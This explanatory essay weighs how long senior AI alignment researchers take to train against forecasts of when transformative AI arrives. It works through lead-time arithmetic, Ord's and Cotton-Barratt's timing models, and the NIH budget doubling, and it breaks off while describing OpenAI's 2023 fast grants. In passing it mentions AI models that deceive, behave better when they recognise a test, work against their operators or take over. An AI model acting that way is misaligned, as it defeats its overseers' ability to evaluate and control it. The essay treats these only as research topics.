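# How long it takes to train senior alignment researchers, and what that means if transformative AI comes soon

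## What a senior alignment researcher does and how long it takes to become one

AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and how to find out whether they do. The problem exists because developers train modern AI models on data and feedback rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and training can leave a model with habits or goals that nobody chose. Some researchers look for training methods that make this less likely. Others build tests for deception, trace the computations inside a network to see how it reaches an answer (interpretability), or design safeguards that should hold even when a model works against its operators. Some do more theoretical work and may go months without running an experiment.

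A funder can commit money to alignment research within weeks, but the senior researchers who decide how to use it are scarce and usually take years to develop. A *senior researcher* here is someone who chooses worthwhile problems, runs projects without supervision and can supervise others. The term refers to ability rather than age or job title, so a 26-year-old can be more senior than a professor who is new to the field.

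*Lead time* is the time between paying for something (a grant, a training place, a recruit) and the first useful research it yields. It matters more in alignment than in most sciences because the field may have a deadline. Alignment research that comes after *transformative AI* is probably too late to influence it. Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress or by being able to take over if misaligned.

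### Carrying out an agenda and setting one

A typical project might test whether a model behaves better when it can recognise a test. Someone has to write one set of prompts that look like tests and another that look like everyday use, make sure the two sets differ in no other way, run the model on both, and work out whether any difference in behaviour could be due to chance. A newcomer who programs well can do much of this research under supervision.

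Before the work starts, the person who sets the agenda has picked the question over a couple of dozen others, with a view on which result would change what an AI developer does. If the results are still unclear after six weeks, they will have to decide whether the experiment has a flaw or the idea was wrong. Researchers use the term *research taste* for the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing and when to drop one.

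Taste probably takes so long to acquire because feedback is slow. A programmer learns within minutes whether code runs, but a researcher may not know whether a question deserved six months of work until the six months are over. At that pace, a researcher finishes only four projects in two years. A *mentor* (a senior researcher who spends part of their working time supervising trainees) can shorten the process somewhat by passing on lessons from projects the trainee never ran.

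Supervising research is partly a separate skill from doing it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring in the field, notes that a person need not be a great researcher to be a great research manager. The definition of a senior researcher therefore combines abilities that people can have separately. Someone may be ready to manage other people's projects but lack the taste to start a new line of work. The review also covers interviews with hiring managers by John Teichman of MATS, a large research training program, who concluded that experienced researchers are so scarce that organisations select for people who can contribute without much supervision. Some independence therefore already helps a candidate get a first job.

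### From first interest to independence

The route has recognisable stages, but the evidence on how long each one takes is poor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports many gaps in the published material, with little information even on the proportion of technical trainees who go on to careers in the field, which should be much easier to measure than when someone became independent. The available evidence is mostly the length of training programs and individuals' accounts of their own careers.

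An alignment researcher first needs basic technical skills: programming, statistics, training and running neural networks, and enough reading to know what others have tried. How long this takes depends almost entirely on the person's background. A computer science graduate already has most of it, while a philosopher or a lawyer may need a year or two.

The next step is a first supervised project, often within a *fellowship*, a mentored research program that lasts months and aims to bring people into alignment research. The Astra Fellowship, for instance, gave one participant six months of full-time work with a mentor. That participant was on its track for *field-building*, which means increasing the number or ability of people in a field rather than doing the research. A project of this size takes someone through the whole cycle once, often on a question the mentor supplied.

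The next stage, a series of research projects, takes the longest. Some people spend it in a doctorate, which typically takes four to six years, and others work as junior staff at a company or nonprofit or move between short grants. Over several projects, they take over more of the decisions, first how to run an experiment, then which experiment to run, and eventually which question to ask. No formal milestone marks when they start choosing their own problems, so even they find it hard to say when it happened.

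Researchers can start learning to supervise before they finish all this. A second-year doctoral student may supervise an intern's project while an adviser still picks the student's own topic. MATS reports that 10% of the alumni who took part before 2025 founded AI safety organisations. Founding an organisation usually means choosing problems and hiring people to work on them, so a minority evidently take on parts of the senior role within a few years of a fellowship. They may not all be ready for it, though, and MATS is prestigious enough to attract applicants who already have a good deal of experience.

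### The dispute over how many years it takes

Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) lists completing a PhD and training promising students in AI safety among the things that can have large benefits, but only after a number of years. In a 2023 online exchange among people in the field, one contributor said he thought many newcomers were becoming convinced that transformative AI was close and dropping everything to work on research that might produce results quickly. He thought they lacked the "toolbox" or the research experience to have much effect in the time they believed they had, though he said he had given the matter only a few hours of dedicated thought.

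A reply in the same exchange agreed that this was true of some people, but argued that most estimates of the years needed are too high. It cited a few people who had made useful contributions within their first year, and several highly respected senior researchers who had only a few years of research experience. On average, those researchers had become senior with less mentorship and infrastructure than newcomers could find by 2023. The reply made the same argument about becoming an expert in a narrow area, such as information security or the governance of computing hardware.

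According to the reply, though, the first-year contributors generally had backgrounds in machine learning or AI, so they had completed the basic technical stage before their first year on alignment. Making a useful contribution also requires much less skill than being senior. A newcomer who runs a good experiment on a mentor's question has contributed something but may still be years away from finding a good question alone.

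The claim about respected senior researchers is more informative because it concerns the right threshold. But it came without names or numbers, and nearly everyone in a field this young has a short record. Someone with three years of experience could rank among the most experienced people in 2023 simply because so few had ten.

How long training takes depends heavily on when you start counting, as another participant in the exchange happened to show while planning his own career. He borrowed a rule from the mathematics of optimal stopping: when options come one at a time, spend the first 1/e of the available time (about 37%) exploring, and commit after that. He expected AI that could kill everyone to arrive in about 15 years, so under the rule he would explore for 15/e, or roughly five and a half years. If he counted his time as a software engineer, he had already used 4 years out of 19.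 Since 19/e is about 7, he had three years left. If he also counted his computer science degree, he had used 8 years out of 23. Since 23/e is about 8.5, he had six months left.

The rule applies only loosely here, because it was built for picking one option from a sequence and doesn't cover acquiring skill. But the accounting problem is general. The same researcher can accurately be said to have taken three years or ten, depending on which years are counted.

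The optimistic view calls for caution in 2026 for two further reasons. First, better infrastructure speeds people up only if senior researchers' time for mentoring keeps pace with the number of newcomers, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes mentors as quite difficult to find. Second, it reports that recent progress in AI has shifted employers' needs towards senior people, and suggests that the need for junior people will probably keep falling. AI models may now do some of the work that made a first-year researcher useful in 2023.

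So the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. A person with solid machine-learning training can plausibly do something useful within a year, and the fastest become senior within a few years. For someone who starts with no technical background, it seems safer to plan for most of a decade.

### When transformative AI might arrive

A few years may be plenty of time or far too long, depending on when transformative AI arrives. A *timeline* is a probability distribution over that date. Forecasters' timelines differ widely, partly because they are forecasting different things.

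The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave dates for an Automated Coder, AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By November, the group was concentrating on two harder milestones (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Roughly, a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather fire all its human researchers than have the best ones in the world but no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI could automate all white-collar work. The August dates assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, and the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

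The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) closer to that last milestone, with a price limit. The system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Ord's definition instead requires AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

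| Forecast | Milestone | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland). 90th percentiles: April 2030, January 2050, October 2070 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
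| Forecasting Research Institute, survey of April–May 2026 | AGI, as judged by a majority of the panel | 80% chance before 2100. If so, expert median 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065); superforecaster median 2047 |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |

The biggest reason for the November forecast was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had unusual access to the company. According to a summary by Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been a surprise), and that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Even in the most aggressive of the August models, an AI-driven speed-up of that size had less than a 4% chance.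 The forecasters made this large change on evidence that outsiders mostly can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), disagrees more broadly. He argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. He uses little if any Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released any that is comparably detailed. He and METR are therefore largely describing different companies, so both could be right about what they saw.

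The Forecasting Research Institute's dates look late by comparison, and they predate METR's report by months. Including the 20% chance that the panel never agrees on AGI this century, which the dates leave out, would move the experts' overall median to somewhere between 2050 and 2065 (a rough calculation, since it multiplies medians). However, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. That is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, though an 18-month record is weak evidence about the 2040s.

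Someone who starts working on alignment in late 2026 and takes three years to become senior, which is fast, would be senior in late 2029. According to the AI Futures Project's November forecast, that is about two years after AI companies could do without any human researchers. Under Ord's distribution, this person has a little under a 90% chance of becoming senior before transformative AI arrives.

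## How a delay changes the value of an investment in people

Spending on people often involves a series of delays, because each stage has to wait for the one before it. In 2022 Chris Leong gave a hypothetical example of a local group whose full effect takes nineteen years. Delays can easily grow that long. Suppose a student group needs a year to find its first committed member, who then spends two years finishing a degree, five on a doctorate and three learning to supervise. Those figures are illustrative (they aren't Leong's), but they add up to eleven years to produce one mentor, who has not yet trained anyone.

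If transformative AI came after 3 years, the student would be about to start the doctorate. If it came after 15, the student group would have a mentor who had supervised for four years, and Leong's group would still be four years short of its full effect. Some smaller benefits would probably come sooner in both cases. Whether the chain is worth starting depends on how much more it would eventually produce than a quicker option, and on how likely it is to finish in time.

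### Which kinds of work gain from an early start

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it, using AI as his main example. Existential risks are those that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

One of his considerations, which he calls *nearsightedness*, favours waiting. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help, so work done later can be better directed. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that a different part of AI mattered more, that policy work would have achieved more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

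He sets four considerations against this:

- *Course setting* means finding out that an effort is heading the wrong way and redirecting it, which saves more the sooner it happens.
- *Self-improvement* covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep. A degree, for example, is worth more at 22 than at 50 because there are more years in which to use it.
- *Growth* is labour that produces more labour later. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well yield a hundred later hours, though growth slows once the most easily interested people have joined, and growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.
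- *Serial depth* applies when steps have to follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure of this one, since the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

Training a researcher falls under three of these. It is self-improvement for the trainee and growth for whoever pays, and it has serial depth because six people with one year of experience each don't add up to one person with six. Training also suffers less from nearsightedness than most research does. Ord points out that general-purpose resources can go to whatever turns out to matter, and someone with good research taste can change topic in a way that a finished paper can't. (This is less true of someone whose training consists mostly of one technique.)

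Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that labour spent on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value. He presented both figures as guesses. He also allowed for some early research on the risks themselves, to find out whether they were credible or to give the subject enough academic standing to attract people.

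Ord's argument assumed a wait of 25 to 35 years, based on a survey of 174 experts in which the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading AI researchers. He recommended a decade weighted towards course setting, self-improvement and growth, with more research on specific risks in the decades after that. The first decade is now over, so on his own schedule direct research should be taking a larger share. His current median for transformative AI is 2038, which is close to the survey's 2040 (for a somewhat different milestone) but now 12 years away.

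### The arithmetic of lead time

Ord's 2014 analysis shows which direction each consideration favors, but not how much better a slow investment has to be than a quick one. A very simple model can give a rough estimate.

Suppose that, in any year before transformative AI arrives, the chance of its arriving that year is the same. Call the rate of arrival *h*. The chance that it still hasn't arrived by year *t* is then e^(−ht). An investment with lead time *L* yields useful work from year *L* until arrival. Adding up the chance that each moment after *L* still comes before arrival gives:

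expected useful years = e^(−hL) / h

The first part, e^(−hL), is the chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived by the time the investment starts to produce results. The second part, 1/h, is the average wait from that point on. This equals the average wait from today, because under a constant rate the chance of arrival in the next year doesn't depend on how many years have passed.

*h* equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the number of years to the median date. A median of 3 years gives an *h* of 0.23 and an average wait of 4.3 years. A median of 15 years gives 0.046 and an average wait of 21.6 years. The averages are longer than the medians because a small chance of a very late arrival raises them.

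The table compares three investments that cost the same but have lead times of half a year, 2 years and 6 years. These range roughly from hiring someone who is nearly ready to paying for a long apprenticeship that produces nothing until the end. The table gives the useful years from each investment, both when the date is uncertain and when everyone knows it in advance.

| Lead time | Arrival known: year 3 | Constant rate, median 3 years | Arrival known: year 15 | Constant rate, median 15 years |
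|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 2.5 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 21.1 |
| 2 years | 1 | 2.7 | 13 | 19.7 |
| 6 years | 0 | 1.1 | 9 | 16.4 |

With a median of 3 years, the 6-year option has to yield about 3.6 times as much per useful year as the half-year option to match it, and the 2-year option 1.4 times as much. With a median of 15 years, those factors fall to 1.3 and 1.07, so almost any real difference in quality would outweigh the delay. A nineteen-year wait like the one in Leong's example would need a factor of about 72 with the 3-year median and 2.4 with the 15-year median.

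If everyone knew that transformative AI would arrive in exactly 3 years, the 6-year option would be worthless, however good the researcher became. If everyone knew it would arrive in year 15, the required factor would be 1.6. So in both cases, the slow option does better when the date is uncertain than when it is fixed at the median.

This is due to the long tail of possible arrival dates. With a median of 3 years, there is still a 25% chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived by year 6, and if it hasn't, the average further wait is 4.3 years. The 6-year option yields value only in those cases, so someone who treats the median as a deadline would value it at zero.

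The tail matters even more to people who are unsure which forecast to believe. Suppose someone gives equal weight to the two constant-rate cases, with medians of 3 and 15 years. Their factor for the 6-year option is 1.4, much closer to the later case's 1.3 than to the earlier case's 3.6, because the later case supplies most of the expected useful years for both options.

Published forecasts often have longer tails than a constant rate would produce. Under a constant rate, the 90th-percentile date is always about 22 times as far away as the 10th. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, a ratio of 33. Even forecasters known for early dates can leave a lot of room for late ones. According to one reply to Ord's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for artificial superintelligence, a more demanding milestone, were 2027 and 2195, and Eli Lifland's were 2028 and 2165.

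### What the formula leaves out

The formula exaggerates the value of a very long tail, because nobody trained in 2026 will be doing research in 2195. If everyone in the comparison retires 30 years from now and the median is 15 years, the factor for the 6-year option rises from 1.3 to 1.4, since the late starter has less time before retirement to make up for the delay. With a median of 3 years, retirement makes almost no difference.

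People leaving the field can have a larger effect. If 5% leave each year, whether during or after training, the factor for a 15-year median rises from 1.3 to 1.7. The 5% is only an illustration, but it shows that departures can matter as much as the date of transformative AI when that date is far off.

Output during training has the opposite effect. The table assumes that the 6-year option yields nothing until year 6, but few real apprenticeships are that unproductive. Suppose a trainee does useful research from the end of the first year at 30% of the rate they will eventually reach. The factor then falls from 3.6 to 2.2 with a median of 3 years, but only from 1.3 to 1.2 with a median of 15. If transformative AI is close, trainees' output during training is therefore a large part of what the money buys.

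The model also assumes that the half-year option yields the same output every year, which understates its value. Someone who starts contributing after six months will usually keep learning, and may become senior on the job at around the time the other person finishes formal training. The 6-year option then has to yield more than the quick starter can produce with years of experience, which is a higher bar than their first-year output. This probably matters most for people with strong technical backgrounds, and less for those who would stay in junior work without the longer training.

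Finally, the formula treats a useful year in 2028 as equal in value to one in 2045. Their values may differ because of the problem's *neglectedness*, or how few people and resources are devoted to it. The more neglected a problem is, the more one addition tends to achieve. Much of the disagreement about slow investments is about how large this effect is.

### Ord's case for slow projects

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord illustrates the effect of delay with his own work as an author. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, publish it and wait at least another year for readers to act on it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a new book keeps 80% of the value it would have if there were no deadline. The book would still be unpublished if transformative AI came after 3 years, but would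 have had about ten years of influence if it came after 15.

Toby Ord once thought there was no time for another book after *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. More generally, he guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it is still their best about half the time after they account for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

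That guess looks cautious if delay is the only drawback. With a constant rate and Ord's median of about 12 years, an option with a 5-year lead time has to be 1.3 times as good as a half-year option, and one with a 10-year lead time 1.7 times as good, so an option that is several times better would easily be worthwhile. With a median of 3 years, the factors are 2.8 and 9, so some 5-year projects would still be worthwhile but very few 10-year ones would. Ord's conclusion therefore depends heavily on his median, even though he advises against thinking in terms of a single date.

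Ord made a similar case in an interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026). According to the summary, the risk of finishing too late might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or a half, but a project with 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative would still be far better. The arithmetic is right, but multiples of that size are more plausible for founding a field or negotiating a treaty than for training one more researcher. A doctorate is unlikely to make someone ten times as productive as they would have been after a good fellowship and five years of work, unless it turns them into one of the few people who set agendas for everyone else.

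Ord concedes that delay isn't the only consideration. AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable today, and he says this effect is sometimes larger than the chance of finishing too late. His book loses a fifth of its value to delay. Any other advantage that made a quick alternative 1.25 times as valuable would matter just as much, so the effect of neglectedness doesn't have to be very strong to outweigh the delay he calculates.

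### How much extra weight early arrival deserves

Cotton-Barratt (2015) makes the neglectedness argument precise in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. Many people will have a chance to work on a danger that arrives in fifty years, but only those already around can work on one that arrives soon.

He starts from the fact that nobody knows whether AI safety will take 100 researcher-years, 1,000, or 10,000. If each tenfold range is about equally likely to contain the amount needed, going from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years raises the chance of success about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. An extra researcher-year therefore adds about ten times as much to that chance when the total work done will be 100 researcher-years as when it will be 1,000. If AI comes early, the total will be smaller, so each contribution counts for more.

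This is also why a long training period can reduce the value of an investment by more than the formula suggests. Someone who becomes a senior researcher in 2032 can contribute as one only if transformative AI comes after that, and in those cases more other people will also have had time to contribute.

Cotton-Barratt defined "soon" as within 20 years and "later" as the 50 years after that. He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and used the medians, which put early arrival at 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. Work aimed at early arrival was estimated to be 1.5 times as well targeted, because people could see the problem more clearly. The late problem was expected to receive ten times the total resources. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and by 10 gives 3.3, so extra direct work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra direct work on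 late arrival.

Cotton-Barratt then built a second model, in which today's work attracts more work later. If someone increases all the work ever done on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher permanently, so it no longer matters how long the growth continues. Extra work is worth more when less has already been done, because the same effort is a larger percentage of a smaller total. The median estimate was that three times as much past work was relevant to late arrival as to early arrival. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so in this model work on late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. He meant the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

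The inputs are weak because three of the four medians come from five people each, who gave their figures without discussing them first, and estimates of the difference in total resources ranged from 1.4 to 30 times. Direct work on early arrival is between about a tenth and about 150 times as valuable as work on late arrival, depending on whether the lowest or highest estimate is used for every input. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

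The estimated probability of early arrival relative to later arrival has changed a great deal since 2015. On Ord's current distribution, transformative AI is more likely to arrive within 20 years than in the following 50. Even the growth model favours early arrival if the first probability is more than a third of the second, provided the other estimates still hold (a decade of further work has surely changed some of them). But "soon" here means within 20 years, which is no argument against a 6-year apprenticeship. If transformative AI came in year 15, the apprentice would still have had nine useful years.

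The argument counts more heavily against slow training when the early case is very early. For the person who gives equal weight to medians of 3 and 15 years, the factor for the 6-year option rises from 1.4 to 2.4 if a useful year is worth 15 times as much in the earlier case. That 15 is Cotton-Barratt's 1.5 multiplied by his 10, and it is probably too high here because the two cases are much closer together than his. However much extra weight the earlier case receives, the factor can't exceed 3.6, its value when only the earlier case matters. Early weighting is therefore a serious objection to slow options that are only a little better than quick ones, but it doesn't outweigh the advantage of an option that is four times better.

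Another reply to Ord's essay argues that most people should focus on early arrival. Its author puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. A constant rate with a median of 5 years fits those figures fairly well and gives a factor of 2.1 for the 6-year option before any extra weighting. The reply also argues that work aimed at early arrival tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. That seems right for training, because someone who learns by doing useful projects can keep going for another decade, whereas someone two years into a programme that is useful only once completed has little to offer if AI arrives then.

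Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether early arrival deserves so much extra weight. *Leverage* is the good that a given resource can do if transformative AI arrives at a given date, regardless of how likely that date is. According to the note, early arrival is more neglected and carries a higher risk of AI takeover, but a later date allows resources to compound, partly because researchers can train other researchers, and gives people more time to work out what would help.

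Preventing a takeover may also be worth more if AI comes later, because the world might handle its other problems better. The note's two estimators put the value of a future without takeover 30–50% higher if AI fully automates AI research by 2035 than if it does so by 2027. Someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. The estimators say they could easily have ranked the 2027 case higher on a different day, so the exact threshold is not very reliable.

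Forethought draws a more useful distinction between people and money. It thinks experienced researchers who can start now plausibly meet the threshold and should focus on scenarios where AI comes early. Funders probably don't meet it, because if AI comes soon, there will be little time to train new researchers or bring them into projects, and a lot of money would go unspent. Forethought therefore suggests that, for work on preventing takeover, funders focus on dates closer to 2035, when the people whose training they fund could be ready.

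## What a sudden rise in research funding buys

Forethought is concerned that money for alignment could arrive before there are people to use it. There is a large precedent in biomedicine. Between 1998 and 2003, the US government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, and then almost stopped increasing it. Biomedicine is far older and larger than AI alignment and had no deadline to meet, but it also depends on people who take many years to train.

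### The doubling of the NIH budget

A bipartisan group in Congress wanted the doubling to take ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five. *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) reports that annual spending rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Adjusted for consumer prices, it rose 76%, compared with 40% over the decade before. Adjusted for the cost of biomedical research, which rose faster than consumer prices, it rose 66%. Growth then slowed to 3% in 2004 and had stopped by 2006. After consumer-price inflation, the 2007 budget was worth 6.6% less than the 2004 budget.

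The R01 is the NIH's standard grant to an individual scientist. A first R01 usually lets someone run their own laboratory instead of working in another scientist's, so it is about the best marker biomedicine has of when a person becomes a senior researcher. It's a rough marker, since people may have the ability for years before they get the grant.

| R01 and equivalent grants | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
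|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from people without a previous grant | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Awards to them | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from previously funded scientists | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Awards to them | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

(Freeman and Van Reenen print two figures for first-time awards in 1998. The lower one, 1,484, is also their figure for 1997 and looks like a slip, so the table uses the other.)

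During the doubling, awards to newcomers rose by 11% and awards to established scientists by 20%. By 2006 the budget was still about twice its 1998 size before adjusting for inflation, yet the NIH made 4% fewer of these awards than in 1998, and 10% fewer to newcomers. The doubled budget had not created a lasting way for more people to lead their own work. The total amount of research may not have fallen, though, because the table counts only each year's new decisions and the NIH was also paying for grants from earlier years.

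Much of the money had gone into larger grants. Between 1997 and 2003, the average award for a new project, including those by established scientists, rose by 59%, from $217,348 to $345,426, while the number of such awards rose by 30%. When money became tight, the NIH at first protected the size of grants and cut the number of new awards by 20%. In 2006 and 2007 it instead trimmed existing grants to pay for new ones, and first-time awards recovered to 1,663.

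Scientists reacted to worse odds by applying more often, because a failed application could mean closing a laboratory. Scientists who won a new award in 2003 had submitted an average of 1.7 times. By 2007 the winners' average was 2.1, and the success rate for first submissions had fallen from 17% to about 8%. Freeman and Van Reenen think the extra rounds of revision delayed projects by perhaps a year. The revisions also took up scientists' time, leaving them less for reviewing one another's proposals.

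### Why young researchers bore most of the cost

The average age of scientists winning their first grants rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005. Scientists aged 35 and under received 22% of R01 grants in 1980 but only 3% in 2005, and the ageing of the scientific workforce explains only a small part of that fall. Freeman and Van Reenen criticize the NIH for not using its large amount of new money to improve young scientists' prospects, but they don't blame the doubling for the trend, which began long before it.

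The money did quickly bring in postdocs, people with a doctorate who work for a few years in a senior scientist's laboratory. Their number rose rapidly during the doubling, while the number of scientists leading laboratories barely changed. Many of the additional postdocs were born abroad, and about half of those had also trained abroad, so the US could recruit them without waiting for its own universities to train them. Other figures in the same paper show a milder imbalance, with postdocs in the biological sciences rising 18% and senior faculty in the life sciences 13%. But postdocs' odds of getting an academic job were already poor. About three-quarters went on to academic jobs in the 1970s, whereas Freeman and Van Reenen expected at most 20–30% of those in the 2000s to find a position in academic research.

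A simple model of investment shows why the end of fast growth is so hard on newcomers. The number of scientists at work in a given year is that year's entrants plus everyone who stayed on from the year before:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t − 1)

Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and 5% of them leave each year. It needs 50 entrants a year to stay the same size. To reach 2,000 scientists in five years, it needs about 271 entrants a year, but once it gets there it needs only 100 a year to stay that size. Nearly two-thirds of the entry positions disappear in a single year, even though the field has not shrunk. If the same growth takes ten years, the field needs about 175 entrants a year, and entry positions fall by 43% at the end.

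Freeman and Van Reenen conclude that funders should grow a field gradually. They also assume that disruption rises faster than the speed of growth, so building five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one. Both points seem right for biomedicine, where a discovery in 2013 is nearly as useful as one in 2003. They matter less for alignment, because a wasteful expansion that produces something before transformative AI arrives may be better than an efficient one that finishes afterwards. How fast to spend in that case is a separate question that depends on more than training.

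There is surprisingly little evidence that the NIH got more science for its money. Biomedical publications from US laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999. Biology and medicine received a larger share of the basic research budget but didn't produce a larger share of American scientific articles. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study by Jacob and Lefgren, which compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who narrowly missed one. Winning had a small effect on how much a scientist later published, though the effect was larger for younger scientists.

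None of this rules out a large benefit. Article counts don't measure quality, and nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling. Jacob and Lefgren compared borderline applicants, some of whom may have found money elsewhere. Still, such a large increase in spending would ideally have produced clearer evidence of a benefit.

### When new money becomes higher pay

Part of the explanation may be that funders were paying more for the same people. Most research spending goes on salaries (Goolsbee 1998, *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*), and the number of trained scientists can't change much in a year or two. If every laboratory gets more money and tries to hire, they mostly bid against one another.

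How much of the new money goes to higher pay rather than more researchers depends on how many people a higher salary attracts. Suppose that a 1% rise in pay brings in *e*% more researchers. If total spending on salaries doubles, the number of researchers grows by a factor of 2^(e/(1+e)) and their pay by a factor of 2^(1/(1+e)). When *e* is zero, pay doubles and the number of researchers stays the same. When *e* is 0.5, the doubled budget pays for 26% more researchers, each paid 59% more. When *e* is 2, it pays for 59% more researchers, each paid 26% more.

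Goolsbee used US survey data on the wages of scientific personnel and found that government research spending raised their pay significantly, especially in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Postrel's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* notes that, in Goolsbee's results, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, got no such increase. That makes it less likely that he was just measuring a general rise in engineers' pay.

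Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how well research funding works may be 30 to 50% too high. A policy conventionally estimated to produce 100 extra units of research would then produce only 67 to 77. This finding comes from American government spending, much of it military, and describes the period before more scientists can be trained. Higher pay should eventually draw more people into science, as Freeman and Van Reenen note, so the shortfall ought to shrink over time.

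For alignment, the estimate is probably too low for engineers and too high for senior researchers. Alignment employs a tiny share of the people who can program and train models, so a modest rise in pay could attract many more of them. But hardly anyone outside the field could set an alignment agenda next month at any salary, because even experienced scientists would first have to learn the field, so *e* for senior researchers may be close to zero.

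Goolsbee also finds that government money crowds out private research, because firms without a subsidy have to pay the higher wages too. He treats this as a drawback. In alignment, whether it is one depends on which employer loses the person. If an engineer would otherwise have made an AI company's models more capable, many alignment funders would be glad to have hired them away. But when one alignment group hires a senior researcher from another, the field gains only what that person can do better in the new job.

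An alternative is to pay for more people to train. Romer (2000), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, argued that the US was wrong to subsidise companies' demand for scientists and engineers without asking whether universities would produce more of them. He thought the way higher education was organised limited how many more it would produce, and proposed programs to increase their number directly.

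Romer's argument is convincing, but the NIH case shows that it matters what kind of researchers the training produces. Biomedicine did get more junior scientists, but many of them could not find positions to move into. Romer was concerned with engineers and scientists for private companies, who can often be useful soon after they qualify. Alignment has more trouble finding supervisors than junior researchers, and a training subsidy that stops at the junior level would not solve that problem. The subsidy would also have no effect in its first year or two, which is when higher pay does.

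### Two quick funding programs for alignment

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced $10 million in December 2023 for outside research on aligning AI systems more capable than humans. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was OpenAI's partner. The call opened on 14 December, and Aschenbrenner's *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2023) gave 18 February as the deadline. OpenAI promised a reply within four weeks of the deadline, according to a copy of the terms in the University of Nairobi's *Super alignment Fast Grants*, so applicants could expect an answer within about three months of the call opening.

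Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could get a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants didn't need alignment experience, and OpenAI said it was looking for people who wanted to start working on the subject.

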